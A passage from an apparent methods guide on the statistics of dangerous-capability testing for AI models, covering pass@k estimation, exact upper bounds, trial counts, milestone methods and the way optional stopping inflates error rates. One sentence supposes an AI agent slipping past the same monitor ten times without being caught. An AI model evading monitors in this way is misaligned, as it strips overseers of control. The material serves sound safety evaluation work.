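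The direction of the bias matters more than its existence. If the suite's tasks are easier for the model than real-world tasks, an upper bound from the suite is conservative for real-world tasks. Anthropic relied on this when it tested Claude 3 Opus on simplified tasks. If developers retire tasks once models solve them, the remaining tasks are harder than the full range, so the suite's upper bound may be too low for that range.

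Human judgement is a weak guide to which case applies. NIST estimated how difficult each GPQA-Diamond question was for 22 language models, and the estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels assigned by the question writers. A suite that looks typical of "tasks taking an expert two to eight hours" may therefore be untypical in how often the model succeeds.

Sometimes the evaluator can make the sampling assumption true. Suppose specialists write short specifications for 60 tasks that together cover the threat they are worried about, then pick 12 at random to build. If the model fails all 12, its average success rate over the 60 is below 22% with 95% confidence. The list is still a matter of judgement, but outsiders can read it and object to what is missing. The evaluator also has to build every task drawn, since dropping the awkward ones would mean the sample was no longer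 random.

A deliberately chosen task can also support a stronger claim than a randomly chosen one. Suppose that every attack of concern requires the model to exploit a certain kind of weakness, and that the exploit is at least as easy in the test as in a real attack. Then the success rate for any complete attack can't exceed the success rate for the exploit in the test. If the model fails the exploit in all 75 trials, the upper bound is 3.9% for every such attack, even though no attacks were sampled. The argument depends on experts being right that no attack of concern can avoid this step.

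## Choose between pass@k and average success

Someone misusing a model may be able to try again after a failure. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts works, can then matter more than the average success rate. For independent attempts at a task with success rate p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with a 10% success rate at a task has a pass@5 of 41% and a pass@20 of 88%.

### Estimating pass@k from a count

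Suppose a model succeeds in 3 of 10 trials and the evaluator wants to know pass@5. Putting the observed rate of 30% into the formula gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. This plug-in estimate is too low on average. If the true rate is 30%, pass@5 is 83%, but the plug-in estimate averages only 76% over many ten-trial tests. This happens because the number of successes varies from test to test, and one success too few lowers the estimate by more than one success too many raises it.

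Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give an estimator without this bias. After c successes in n trials, it is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

The pass@k estimate is the share of possible groups of k trials that include at least one success. With c successes in n trials, C(n − c, k) of the C(n, k) groups contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k). For example, ten trials contain 252 groups of five. If three of the trials succeed, 21 of those groups contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

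An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. If a task's true success rate is 30%, estimates of pass@5 from ten trials have a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. When k equals the number of trials, n, the trials form only one group of k, so the estimate for a task is either 0% or 100%. Chen and colleagues ran 200 trials per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

The evaluator can get an interval for pass@k on one task by putting both ends of the exact interval for p into the pass@k formula, because pass@k rises with p. After 3 successes in 10 trials, the 95% interval of 7% to 65% for p becomes 29% to 99.5% for pass@5. Coverage stays the same, since the new interval contains the true pass@5 exactly when the old one contains the true p.

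When all n trials fail, the same step gives a 95% upper bound on pass@k of

1 − 0.05^(k/n).

If all n trials fail, the upper bound on pass@k for k = n is 95%, however large n is. So ten failures in ten trials can't rule out a 90% chance that another ten attempts would include a success.

### The same average with different pass@k

A suite's pass@k, the mean of its tasks' pass@k values, depends on how successes are spread across tasks. Both suites below have an average success rate of 20%.

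| Success rates on ten tasks | Average | pass@10 | All ten attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% on every task | 20% | 89% | 0.00001% |
| 100% on two tasks, 0% on eight | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Retrying helps a lot in the first suite and not at all in the second. For a given average, pass@k is highest when every task has the same success rate. It is lowest, and equal to the average, when each task either always succeeds or always fails. So if U is an upper bound on the fixed-suite average, 1 − (1 − U)^k is an upper bound on the suite's pass@k. If all 100 attempts on ten tasks fail, the upper bounds are about 3% for the average and 26% for pass@10.

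The evaluator should estimate pass@k for each task and then average the estimates, as Milletarì and Kundu advise. Suppose a model attempts five tasks ten times each and succeeds 9, 6, 1, 0 and 0 times. Chen and colleagues' estimator gives pass@5 values of 100%, 100%, 50%, 0% and 0%, which average 50%. Pooling the trials first gives a success rate of 32%, and putting that rate into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a pass@5 of 85%. The pooled calculation treats retries as equally helpful on every task, including the two that the model may never solve.

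If the evaluator ran exactly k trials on every task, each task is either solved or not, and the exact binomial interval applies to the number of tasks solved. Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 situational-awareness tasks with 50 trials on each, so the 95% interval for pass@50 is 6% to 61%. This interval covers the average pass@50 over the 11 tasks, and also the average over a wider set of tasks if the 11 are a random sample from it.

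### What "at least one success in ten" detects

Some policies count a task as passed if the model succeeds at least once in ten tries, as Anthropic's five-task threshold did. Pass@10 is the chance that a model passes a task under this rule.

| True success rate | Chance of at least one success in ten |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 20% | 89% |
| 30% | 97% |

If a model fails all ten trials, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its success rate is below 26%. The rule doesn't test whether the rate is at least 10%, because a model with a rate of exactly 10% will fail all ten trials in 35% of tests.

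A single success is also weak evidence about the rate. The one-sided 95% lower bound after one success in ten trials is 0.5%, so the model may have been lucky. Luck matters more when a success on any task in the suite triggers a policy response. A model with a 1% success rate on each of 12 tasks has a 70% chance of at least one success in 120 trials. The evaluator should know that the rule is this sensitive, though the response may still be warranted, because a 1% rate may be dangerous when someone can retry often.

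The rule is also a weak test of pass@10 itself. If the trigger is a pass@10 of 50%, a model exactly at the trigger will fail all ten trials in half of all tests. That trigger corresponds to a per-trial success rate of 6.7%, and it takes 44 straight failures to bring the upper bound below that rate.

### When k exceeds the number of trials

An attacker may be able to attempt a task a thousand times when the evaluator tried it only ten times. Chen and colleagues' estimator doesn't work when k is larger than n, because n trials don't contain a group of k. The bounds still work, but usually only the lower one is useful. After one success in ten trials, pass@100 is at least 40% with 95% confidence. After ten failures, the upper bound on pass@100 is practically 100%.

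Running many more trials and tasks doesn't remove the problem. Ye analysed a small reasoning model with 128 attempts at each of 1,060 mathematics problems. The 95% interval for its pass@1024 was 88.5% to 100%. The model had never solved about 11% of the problems, but it might still have a small positive success rate on each of them. For example, a model with a 0.5% success rate on a problem has a 53% chance of failing all 128 attempts but a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024. Ye recommends reporting only the lower bound when k is far above n.

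The gap is even wider with the short runs common in capability tests. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) makes this point about a kind of training in which a model attempts each problem eight times. A model can be capable of solving a problem within 256 attempts and still fail all eight. If pass@256 is 50%, all eight attempts fail 98% of the time.

Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that adding tasks generally can't make up for running fewer than k trials per task. For a task with success probability p, the chance of each possible number of successes in n trials is a polynomial in p of degree n. The distribution of these counts therefore depends only on the averages of p, p², and so on up to pⁿ over the population of tasks, while pass@k depends on powers up to p^k. When n is less than k, two populations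 can have the same distribution of counts but different pass@k, however many tasks the evaluator samples.

To see how much this matters, they used public data in which models had made 10,000 attempts at each problem, and asked what an evaluator could learn from 16 attempts per problem and an unlimited supply of similar problems. For Llama-3-70B on MATH, a set of competition problems, the share still unsolved after 1,000 attempts could have been anywhere from 0.003% to 7.6%. The full data put it at 3.1%. Increasing the 16 attempts to 64 removed most of the uncertainty in this case, narrowing the range to 3.1% to 3.2%.

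Real tests also have a limited number of tasks. Singh and Singh give an exact interval for that case, based only on the number of tasks with no success. Its lower end uses the fact that extra attempts can't reduce the chance of succeeding at least once, so a lower bound on pass@16 is also a lower bound on pass@1000. In simulated tests based on the same MATH data, the interval for pass@1000 was typically wide, from 72% to 100%.

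### What extrapolations assume

A narrower answer requires an assumption about how success rates vary across tasks, especially near zero. The most common method plots pass@k against k on logarithmic axes, fits a straight line and extends it, which assumes a power law. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out that the errors in the plotted values are correlated because the values all come from the same trials. They add that a power law may hold only at values of k beyond the data. In their comparisons, the fitted lines often predicted success rates above 100%.

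They instead fit a beta-binomial model to the counts and calculate pass@k from the fitted beta distribution. They also spend more attempts on the tasks with the fewest successes, because tasks with low success rates have the most influence on pass@k when k is large. They tested the method on mathematics and programming problems and on harmful requests, using data with 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 items. Its predictions for up to 1,000 attempts were more accurate than those of earlier methods across the models and data sets they tried.

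Singh and Singh checked beta forecasts of pass@1000 based on 64 attempts per problem. On three of four data sets, the forecasts were 1 to 4 percentage points too low, which makes a model look slightly safer than it is. On the fourth, which consisted of school arithmetic problems, the forecast failure rate was 0.001%, while the best estimate was 0.2%. The forecast failure rate was therefore about 200 times too low, but the error in pass@1000 was only 0.2 points, and few triggers would be sensitive to it.

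This is encouraging for large benchmarks, but a dangerous-capability suite provides much less data. A dozen tasks give little evidence about the shape of the distribution of success rates near zero. If every trial fails, the best-fitting beta distribution puts all the success rates at zero, so the forecast pass@k is 0% for every k. The forecast also assumes that attempts at a task are independent and have the same success rate. Kazdan and colleagues exclude methods that learn from earlier attempts, such as repairing code after an error message or adapting a harmful request after a refusal. An attacker can use such methods, so the real chance of success after k attempts may be higher than any of these forecasts.

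### Matching the measure to the threat

If pass@k is the right measure because the actor can retry easily and recognise success, k should be the number of attempts that actor could realistically make, which may be far more than the evaluator ran. Recognising success is as important as retrying. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle pick the best of k samples. One of their models solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with a single sample. With 100 samples and a set of tests to identify a correct one, it solved 77.5%. When they instead picked the sample to which the model assigned the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%.

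Someone breaking into a server will usually know when an attempt has worked, but someone following instructions for making a pathogen may not know for weeks, and may never be sure. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that an imperfect check limits what retrying can achieve, whatever the computing budget. Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of attempts, and the user's check accepts every real success but also 5% of failures. The first result to pass the check then has only a 17% chance of being a real success (0.01/0.0595). In the paper's experiments on programming problems, the best number of attempts was often below ten once false successes were penalized.

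The test settings should also match the threat. Chen and colleagues found that a higher sampling temperature, which makes output more random, works better when k is large, because varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. For one small model, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. An evaluator who measures the success rate at a low temperature and converts it to pass@100 may underestimate the chance that an attacker using a higher temperature will succeed.

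If an actor gets only one try, perhaps because a failed attack alerts the defenders, the right measure is the average success rate. Pass@k would make the model look more dangerous than it is. For example, if every task has the same success rate, a pass@10 of 89% means that a single attempt fails about four times in five.

Some plans work only if every attempt succeeds. For example, an AI agent may have to get past the same monitor ten times without being caught once. The probability that all k attempts succeed is p^k, which Milletarì and Kundu call pass^k. A 90% success rate gives a pass^10 of only 35%. With c successes in n trials, the unbiased estimator is C(c, k)/C(n, k), so 3 successes in 10 give a pass^2 of 7%. The plug-in estimate is 9%, which is too high on average, whereas the plug-in estimate of pass@k is too low on average. After ten failures in ten trials, the upper bound is 26%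 for p but only about 0.1% for five successes in a row. A developer who relies on the 0.1% figure has to show that the harm requires an unbroken run, since a plan that tolerates one failure can be much more likely to succeed.

The choice between pass@k and average success can change the conclusions drawn about real models. In Milletarì and Kundu's tests on office tasks, further training raised a model's average success rate by about 9 points, but the difference was no longer statistically significant at pass@5, and at pass@20 the models with and without the training were almost indistinguishable. The training seems mainly to have made the model more reliable at tasks it could already do sometimes. If these had been dangerous tasks, the training would have helped an attacker with one try far more than an attacker with twenty.

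The ranking of two models can reverse as k increases. Ye cites an analysis that compared a reasoning model with a version of it that had further training. The version with further training had a higher pass@k for k up to 10 and a lower one for k between 61 and 128.

### The case against pass@k

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Don't Pass@k* that evaluators should stop using pass@k to compare models because its rankings are unstable when there are few trials. They propose a Bayesian estimate instead. In the simplest version, each problem starts with a uniform prior, so c successes in n trials give an estimated success rate of (c + 1)/(n + 2). A model's score is the average of these estimates, with an interval around it, and an evaluator declares one model better only if the intervals don't overlap. With a uniform prior, the method always ranks models in the same order as their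 average success rates, because it pulls every score towards 50% by the same proportion. It can also handle partial credit.

Hariri and colleagues first tested the idea on 11 simulated models. Each model was a set of 30 biased coins, one for each problem, and the models' average success rates ranged from 23% to 73%. The Bayesian ranking approached the true order faster than rankings by pass@2, pass@4 or pass@8. They then ran real models 80 times on each problem in four mathematics competitions and counted the trials it took for a ranking of 11 models to settle. On one competition, the Bayesian ranking settled after 44 trials on average, compared with about 70 for the best version of pass@k, and on another it settled after 27, compared with about 49. On a third, AIME 2025, even the Bayesian ranking did not reliably settle within 80 trials.

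The comparison favours the average by design. The correct ranking was the ranking by average success over all 80 trials for the real models, and by true average in the simulation. Pass@k measures something different, so it was marked wrong whenever its ranking differed, and this would happen even without noise. But noise was clearly part of the problem, since every method in the simulation eventually reached the same ranking and pass@k took longer.

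The objection mostly doesn't apply to a trigger on a single task, because there is nothing to rank and pass@k contains the same information as p. The evaluator can convert a trigger on pass@k into a trigger on p without adding noise, as with the 50% and 6.7% above, and then use the exact bound. But a trigger on pass@k often corresponds to a very low success rate, which takes many trials to rule out.

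On a suite, replacing pass@k with the average would change what the trigger means. The two suites with averages of 20% would get the same score, although an attacker with ten tries would succeed at a randomly chosen task 89% of the time in one and 20% in the other. The average is more stable, but that doesn't help if it measures the wrong risk. Hariri and colleagues' complaint about missing uncertainty still applies to bare scores such as Google's 11 out of 12.

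Their own interval is a poor choice for a trigger when successes are rare. After 100 failures on ten tasks, the uniform prior gives an estimated average of 8.3%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 13%. The exact upper bound is 3%, below the entire Bayesian interval. If the true average were 8.3%, the chance of 100 failures would be less than one in 5,000. The Bayesian estimate is too high because each of the ten tasks has its own uniform prior, which amounts to assuming in advance that the suite's average is close to 50%. This does no harm in a ranking, because it shifts all the models together. With a trigger of 10%, however, the interval's upper end of 13% would stop the developer from clearing a model whose exact upper bound is 3%.

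Hariri and colleagues also suggest using an older version's results as the prior for a new one. In their simulations, a little old data improved rankings when trials were few, but too much made them worse later on. For a trigger, this prior is risky if the new version is more capable. The old version's failures will lower the new version's estimated success rate, and the developer may clear it because a weaker model failed the tests.

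## Work out how many trials and tasks are needed

Before running a test, an evaluator can use the exact bound to work out how large the test must be. Ten trials, for example, can't show that a model's success rate is below a 10% trigger, because the upper bound would be 26% even if the model failed every trial.

### The smallest test that can clear a model

The cheapest result that can clear a model is an unbroken run of failures. A model whose success rate is exactly the trigger T fails n trials in a row with probability (1 − T)^n, and the evaluator needs that probability to be no higher than the permitted error α. Taking logarithms gives

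n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − T).

The inequality reverses because ln(1 − T) is negative. For a 10% trigger and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 28.4, so the test needs 29 trials.

| Trigger | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 20% | 11 | 14 | 21 |
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |

Halving a low trigger roughly doubles the number of trials needed, and moving from 95% to 99% confidence increases it by about half. If the trigger refers to pass@k, the evaluator multiplies the number of trials by k before rounding up. For example, a 10% trigger on pass@20 requires 569 straight failures at 95% confidence.

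### Power

A test can have enough trials to clear a model and still be unlikely to clear one whose true success rate is below the trigger. To be cleared in a 29-trial test, a model must fail every trial. A model with a true rate of 5%, half the 10% trigger, does so in only 23% of tests. In the other 77%, the developer can't show that the model is below the trigger. Even a model with a 1% rate is cleared only 75% of the time.

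The *power* of a test is the probability that it will clear a model whose true success rate is a stated distance below the trigger. JMP's *Statistical Methods in Reliability*, a page on planning equipment tests, notes that zero-failure plans are more likely to pass when the true reliability is much better than the target. For a capability test to have an 80% chance of clearing a model, the model's true success rate must be about a thirteenth of the trigger. This factor, ln 0.05 / ln 0.8 ≈ 13.4, is nearly the same for every low trigger.

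Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes the same weakness in terms of how strongly the evidence favors one harm rate over another. The 299 failed attempts that put the 95% bound below 1% are only about 4.5 times as likely if the harm rate is 0.5% as they are if it is 1%. Kaur's formula requires 458 failed attempts to make them ten times as likely.

To raise power, the evaluator runs more trials and allows some successes. For x allowed successes, the number of trials needed is the smallest n at which a model with a success rate exactly at the trigger has at most a 5% chance of x or fewer successes. In a spreadsheet, =BINOM.DIST(2, 61, 0.1, TRUE) gives the chance of two or fewer successes in 61 trials with a 10% trigger. Replacing 0.1 with 0.05 gives the power for a model with a 5% success rate.

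| Successes allowed | Trials | Chance of clearing a 5% model | Chance of clearing a 1% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% | 75% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% | 98% |
| 5 | 103 | 59% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 179 | 81% | practically 100% |

An 80% chance of clearing a 5% model takes 179 trials. The plan with ten allowed successes needs 167 trials and reaches only 78%.

The evaluator should choose one of these exact sizes, because a few extra trials can make a test worse. With 45 trials, one success is still too many, so the model has to fail all 45 instead of all 29. A model with a 5% success rate does that in 10% of tests. With 46 trials, one success is allowed, and the same model's chance of clearing rises to 32%. These numbers hold only if the evaluator fixes the plan in advance, since running 29 trials and extending to 46 after a success needs a different rule.

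### Triggers close to the expected rate

The normal approximation is unreliable for computing a bound from a few trials, but it is good enough for planning large tests. For a true rate p, 95% confidence and 80% power, it gives

n ≈ [(1.645 · √(T(1 − T)) + 0.842 · √(p(1 − p))) / (T − p)]².

For p = 5% and T = 10%, this gives 183 trials, close to the exact 179. Because of the denominator, halving the distance between the true rate and the trigger roughly quadruples the number of trials. Against a 10% trigger, the developer needs 46 trials for a model with a true rate of 1%, 61 for one at 2%, about 1,300 for one at 8% and about 5,400 for one at 9%. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies exact bounds to failures of reinforcement-learning systems, reports the same rapid growth as the observed rate approaches the threshold.

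A policy author who sets the trigger just above the current model's estimated rate has largely decided that the next model will need safeguards, since no affordable test is likely to show that its rate is below the trigger. That may be the right decision if the trigger marks the point where serious harm begins. Raising the trigger just to make the test cheaper would be a mistake. A developer whose model has an 8% success rate can still argue from other evidence that it is safe to release, or apply the safeguards and skip the 1,300 runs.

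### Counting tasks instead of trials

For the fixed-suite average, the numbers above are totals across all tasks, provided every task gets the same number of trials. Twelve tasks with 15 trials each give 180 trials, enough for the plan that allows 11 successes.

For a claim about new tasks, the same numbers apply to tasks instead of trials. In the worst case, the model always solves some tasks and never solves the rest, so repeating a task adds no information. Showing that a model is below a 10% trigger then requires 29 randomly drawn tasks, with none solved, and a 20% trigger requires 14. Google's newer cyber suite has 13 tasks and a bound of 21%, so it is one task too small for the 20% trigger.

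Power is an even bigger problem here. An evaluator who counts one result per task would need 179 tasks for an 80% chance of clearing a model with a 5% population average against a 10% trigger. Evidence that success rates vary less between tasks can reduce that number. For example, with the median intraclass correlation that Zhou and colleagues measured on programming problems, ten trials on each of about 22 tasks would be equivalent to one trial on each of 29 tasks in an all-failure test. The evaluator would then have to justify using that correlation for a different kind of task.

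### Planning a test, with costs

Suppose a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards once a model completes a particular simulated network attack in 20% of attempts. Each run costs $85, roughly what it cost AISI to run Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones.

1. State the claim. Here it is that the success rate on this network is below 20%, with 95% confidence and a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.
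2. Guess the true rate from evidence that already exists, such as older models' results. The developer guesses 5%, and takes 10% as a pessimistic alternative.
3. Choose the power. The developer wants at least an 80% chance of clearing a 5% model.
4. List the exact plans and their prices, as in the table below.
5. Write down the chosen plan, the rule for deciding success and the treatment of faulty runs before the first trial.
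6. Run every planned trial and report the bound, whatever the result.

| Trials | Successes allowed | Cost of runs | Chance of clearing a 5% model | Chance of clearing a 10% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | $1,190 | 49% | 23% |
| 22 | 1 | $1,870 | 70% | 34% |
| 30 | 2 | $2,550 | 81% | 41% |
| 82 | 10 | $6,970 | over 99% | 81% |

The 30-trial plan meets the target. It costs $1,360 more than the smallest test, which would give a model with a 5% success rate slightly less than even odds of clearing. In 30 trials, a model with one success clears because its upper bound is 15%, while three successes raise the bound to 24%, which is too high. A developer who thinks the true rate may well be 10% should pay for 82 trials, which is still cheap compared with delaying a release.

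The budget changes greatly if the policy covers networks of this kind in general. If each network costs $10,000 to build, the 14-network plan costs $140,000 before any runs, and the 30-network plan costs $300,000. Building the networks accounts for about 99% of the total cost.

Giving each attempt fewer tokens saves money, but it also changes the success rate that the test measures. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that raising the token limit changes both the measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve. On The Last Ones, AISI had 15 runs of Claude Opus 4.5 up to 10 million tokens but only 5 up to 100 million. None completed the range, so the upper bounds on the success rate are 18% at the smaller budget and 45% at the larger one. The 18% bound is tighter, but it is weak evidence about an attacker who can afford 100 million tokens.

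### Scoring intermediate steps

If the budget won't cover enough full trials, recording how far each run got makes the results more informative, but it doesn't lower the upper bound on the task's success rate. Every run that completes the task also passes each required step, so at least as many runs pass a given step as complete the task. The upper bound on the step's pass rate is therefore at least as high as the bound on the task's success rate.

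Partial scores can reduce the number of runs needed if the evaluator assumes how partial progress relates to completing the attack. Suppose experts are confident that any model able to complete the attack in 10% of attempts would reach step 16 in at least half of them. Five runs that all stop before step 16 would then be enough to clear the model, instead of 29 runs that all fail to finish. This reduction depends entirely on the experts' judgement, which is hard to check until some model can complete the attack.

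Kaur makes a more general case for such tests. If a procedure succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failure multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. With fixed prompts that distinguish a 0.1% harm rate from a 0.05% one, an evaluator would need about 4,400 harmless answers to shift the odds as much. These figures are illustrative, and evaluators rarely know the two success rates. But before running hundreds of trials on a hard task, it is often worth looking for an easier version that a dangerous model would almost certainly solve.

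### Multiplying stage-by-stage success rates

Runs that stop early provide no evidence of how the model would perform on later steps. When AISI tested the first version of Claude Mythos Preview on its industrial range, Cooling Tower, the model got stuck in the ordinary office-network sections. AISI noted that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

The *milestone method*, which Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2024, starts the model at each stage in turn. The evaluator splits the task into stages that the model must complete in order, prepares the state in which each stage begins, and runs several trials from there. The estimated success rate for the whole task is the product

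P(task) = P(stage 1) · P(stage 2 | stage 1) · … · P(stage k | stages 1 to k − 1).

If a task has two stages, each with a 5% success rate, the overall success rate is 1 in 400. A hundred full runs have a 78% chance of producing no successes, and only about five of them will reach the second stage. Running a hundred trials of each stage separately takes about the same amount of work if each stage is half the task. Multiplying the two measured success rates then gives an estimate of the overall rate with a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points, compared with 0.50 for the full runs.

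In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024), Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues proved that splitting a task this way never increases the variance when the stages' success rates multiply as assumed. Their proof uses an approximate formula for the variance of a product, but the result also holds for the exact variance.

They then tested the method on ten short tasks involving code, logic and arithmetic, with two to eight stages each. The models were GPT-4o and, for some of the easier tasks, GPT-3.5-turbo. They ran 100 full attempts per task and 100 trials per stage, starting each later stage from one of the model's own successful attempts at the previous stage. When they counted a full attempt as successful only if the model submitted every intermediate answer correctly and in order, the observed rate fell within the method's 97.5% interval on nine of the ten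 tasks. The miss on the other task depended on a single success in 100 attempts.

When only the final answer counted, the observed rate fell outside the interval on seven of the ten tasks, each time above the upper limit. Two of these misses were by less than two percentage points, which is within the error of 100 attempts, but others were large.

| Task | Observed success rate | Milestone estimate | Milestone upper limit | Expert-assisted estimate |
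|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify and run a script | 3% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Scavenger hunt through folders | 79% | 39% | 48% | 0.4% |
| Amounts of freon | 91% | 56% | 65% | 0.2% |
| Debug a program | 40% | 36% | 45% | 5% |

The estimates were too low because the models often reached the right answer without completing the stages as expected. They could skip a stage, do the stages out of order, or solve one without submitting it in the expected form. Højmark and colleagues chose highly sequential tasks, which should favour the method, and they expect the bias to be worse on complex real-world tasks.

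The choice of starting state can also bias the estimate in either direction. On the script task, few attempts passed the first stage, and those that did were poor starting points for the second. Starting the second stage from a human-written solution raised the estimate to 4.3%, above the 1% the model achieved under the strict grading.

For someone trying to clear a model, underestimation is the dangerous error. A milestone estimate above the trigger is a good reason for alarm, though an unusually helpful starting state could cause a false alarm. An estimate below the trigger doesn't show that the model's true success rate is below it.

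### A later analysis of all-failure records

Multiplying the success rates of a task's stages looks most attractive when every trial fails. In the original tests, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten unguided trials at each of the four stages of a task called "Implement paper". If the stage success rates can be multiplied, the 97.5% upper confidence bound on either model's chance of completing the whole task in one attempt is about 1 in 16,600. Forty failures at the whole task would give a much weaker bound of 9%.

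In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) used this record to calculate how many attempts someone could make before the chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, counting each try at a single stage as one attempt. If every failure sends the model back to the beginning, the limit is 169 attempts by a formula and 185 by a computer-assisted calculation. If the model keeps the stages it has already passed, the limit is only 10, because four successes anywhere among the attempts complete the task.

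The gap widens with the number of attempts. Suppose the evaluator wants to show, with the same confidence, that a million attempts have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a four-stage task. The method requires about 1,200 failures if each failure resets progress and about 16 million if it doesn't. A hacker who steals a password usually still has it after the next step fails, so the larger number often applies to cyberattacks.

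Both calculations assume that the model's chance of passing a stage in real use, after any history of earlier attempts, never exceeds its chance from the prepared starting state. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and stress that the test doesn't check it. A hidden common cause can make it false. Suppose that the model passes every stage for the 5% of users who have a certain set-up, and none for everyone else. Trials with randomly chosen users would show a 5% success rate at each of two stages, which gives a product of 0.25%, but the true rate for the whole task is 5%. The calculations also assume that the model can't skip or bypass a stage, and the method failed in the 2024 experiments because this assumption didn't hold.

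Bounding a single unavoidable stage, such as the exploit that every attack of concern requires, is safer than multiplying bounds across stages. If the model fails all 29 trials at that stage, the upper bound on its success rate for the whole task is below 10%. This requires no assumption about the other stages, provided that the prepared state is at least as favourable as any the model would reach by itself. The bound is much weaker than the product, but much easier to defend.

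### Expert-assisted estimates

Phuong and colleagues fell back on a method called *expert best-of-N* for stages that the model never passed. At every step, the model generates N next actions, and the evaluator ranks them by the probability the model assigned to them. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first action that seems likely to make progress. If the expert picks the action in position i, the estimated success rate for the task is multiplied by 1/(i(i + 1)), so the estimate is lower when the expert passes over more of the model's preferred actions.

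This factor is at most one half, even when the model's first choice was right and nearly every alternative would have worked too. Ten trivial steps therefore reduce the estimate to 1 in 1,024 or less. Højmark and colleagues tested the method on the same ten tasks, with 16 candidate actions at each step and three assisted runs per task. It underestimated the success rate on all ten, and its estimates had little relation to the real rates. The highest estimate was 14%, for a task that the model solved 76% of the time unaided. The researchers had left failed assisted runs out of the average, which should have raised the estimates.

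Importance sampling estimates rare events by making them more common and then reweighting the results. Here, the correct weight for an action is its probability under the model alone divided by its probability under the expert's selection. The fixed factor depends on neither probability. A conversion table can't repair the estimates afterwards either, because adding trivial steps to an easy task can give it the same score as a hard one. Expert assistance can still show whether a model can complete a task with help, and where it needs that help, but it doesn't provide a success rate to compare with a trigger.

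### What reliability engineering learned

Engineers who test equipment use the same formula with success and failure swapped. ReliaWiki's *Non-Parametric Binomial Test Design Example* shows that 11 units must survive a test to demonstrate 80% reliability with 90% confidence. It takes the same number of failures to clear a model against a 20% trigger at that confidence. Some reliability papers also swap the labels for the two errors, using α for the probability of rejecting a good system and β for the probability of accepting a bad one.

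The method becomes impractical at very low failure rates. Aircraft are commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system has a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, testing one copy until it first fails would take over a million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years.

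Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with Bayesian methods. If someone starts with no useful prior information and a program runs for time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). So a thousand hours without failure give only even odds of another thousand. They also considered other evidence, including the development method's track record, redundant versions of the program and formal proof. Each added some confidence, but even together they fell far short of the strictest requirements.

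A proof can replace sampling if it covers almost all of a program's inputs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate of one in a billion by sampling alone would take about 3 billion failure-free runs, but that no further runs are needed if a proof covers all but a billionth of the inputs, weighted by probability. Evaluators have no comparable proof of what a language-model agent will do on a network.

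Most capability triggers require far fewer trials, since a 10% trigger needs dozens rather than billions. But the number rises sharply when an attacker can retry many times. To show with 95% confidence that someone with 1,000 independent attempts has less than a 10% chance of any success, an evaluator needs about 28,400 consecutive failures. At $85 per run, that would cost about $2.4 million.

Some developers could afford it. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied ever setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They said the limit depends on the claim, the confidence required and the money available, and that cheaper computing had moved it. They added that as tests grow, doubts about the test equipment and the rule for judging each result start to matter more than the number of runs. A reviewer shown 28,400 failures should therefore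 ask first whether the grader would have recognised a success.

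## Stop early, add trials or test several versions

A 95% bound is valid for a test whose size the evaluator fixed in advance. In practice, people look at results as they arrive and adjust what they do next. Suppose the trigger is 10% and an evaluator plans to run 29 trials and clear the model if it fails them all. The model succeeds once. The evaluator knows that a 46-trial test would have allowed one success, so they run 17 more trials, see no further success and clear the model.

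If the model's true rate is exactly 10%, the 29-trial test would wrongly clear it 4.7% of the time and the 46-trial test 4.8%. But this evaluator clears the model if it passes either test, which has a probability of

0.9²⁹ + (29 · 0.1 · 0.9²⁸) · 0.9¹⁷ = 4.7% + 2.5% = 7.2%.

The first term is the chance of no successes in 29 trials, and the second is the chance of exactly one success in 29 trials followed by 17 failures. If the evaluator would also extend to 61 trials after a second success and to 76 after a third, the error rate is 10.3%. With no limit on extensions, a model with a true success rate of exactly 10% is certain to be cleared eventually.

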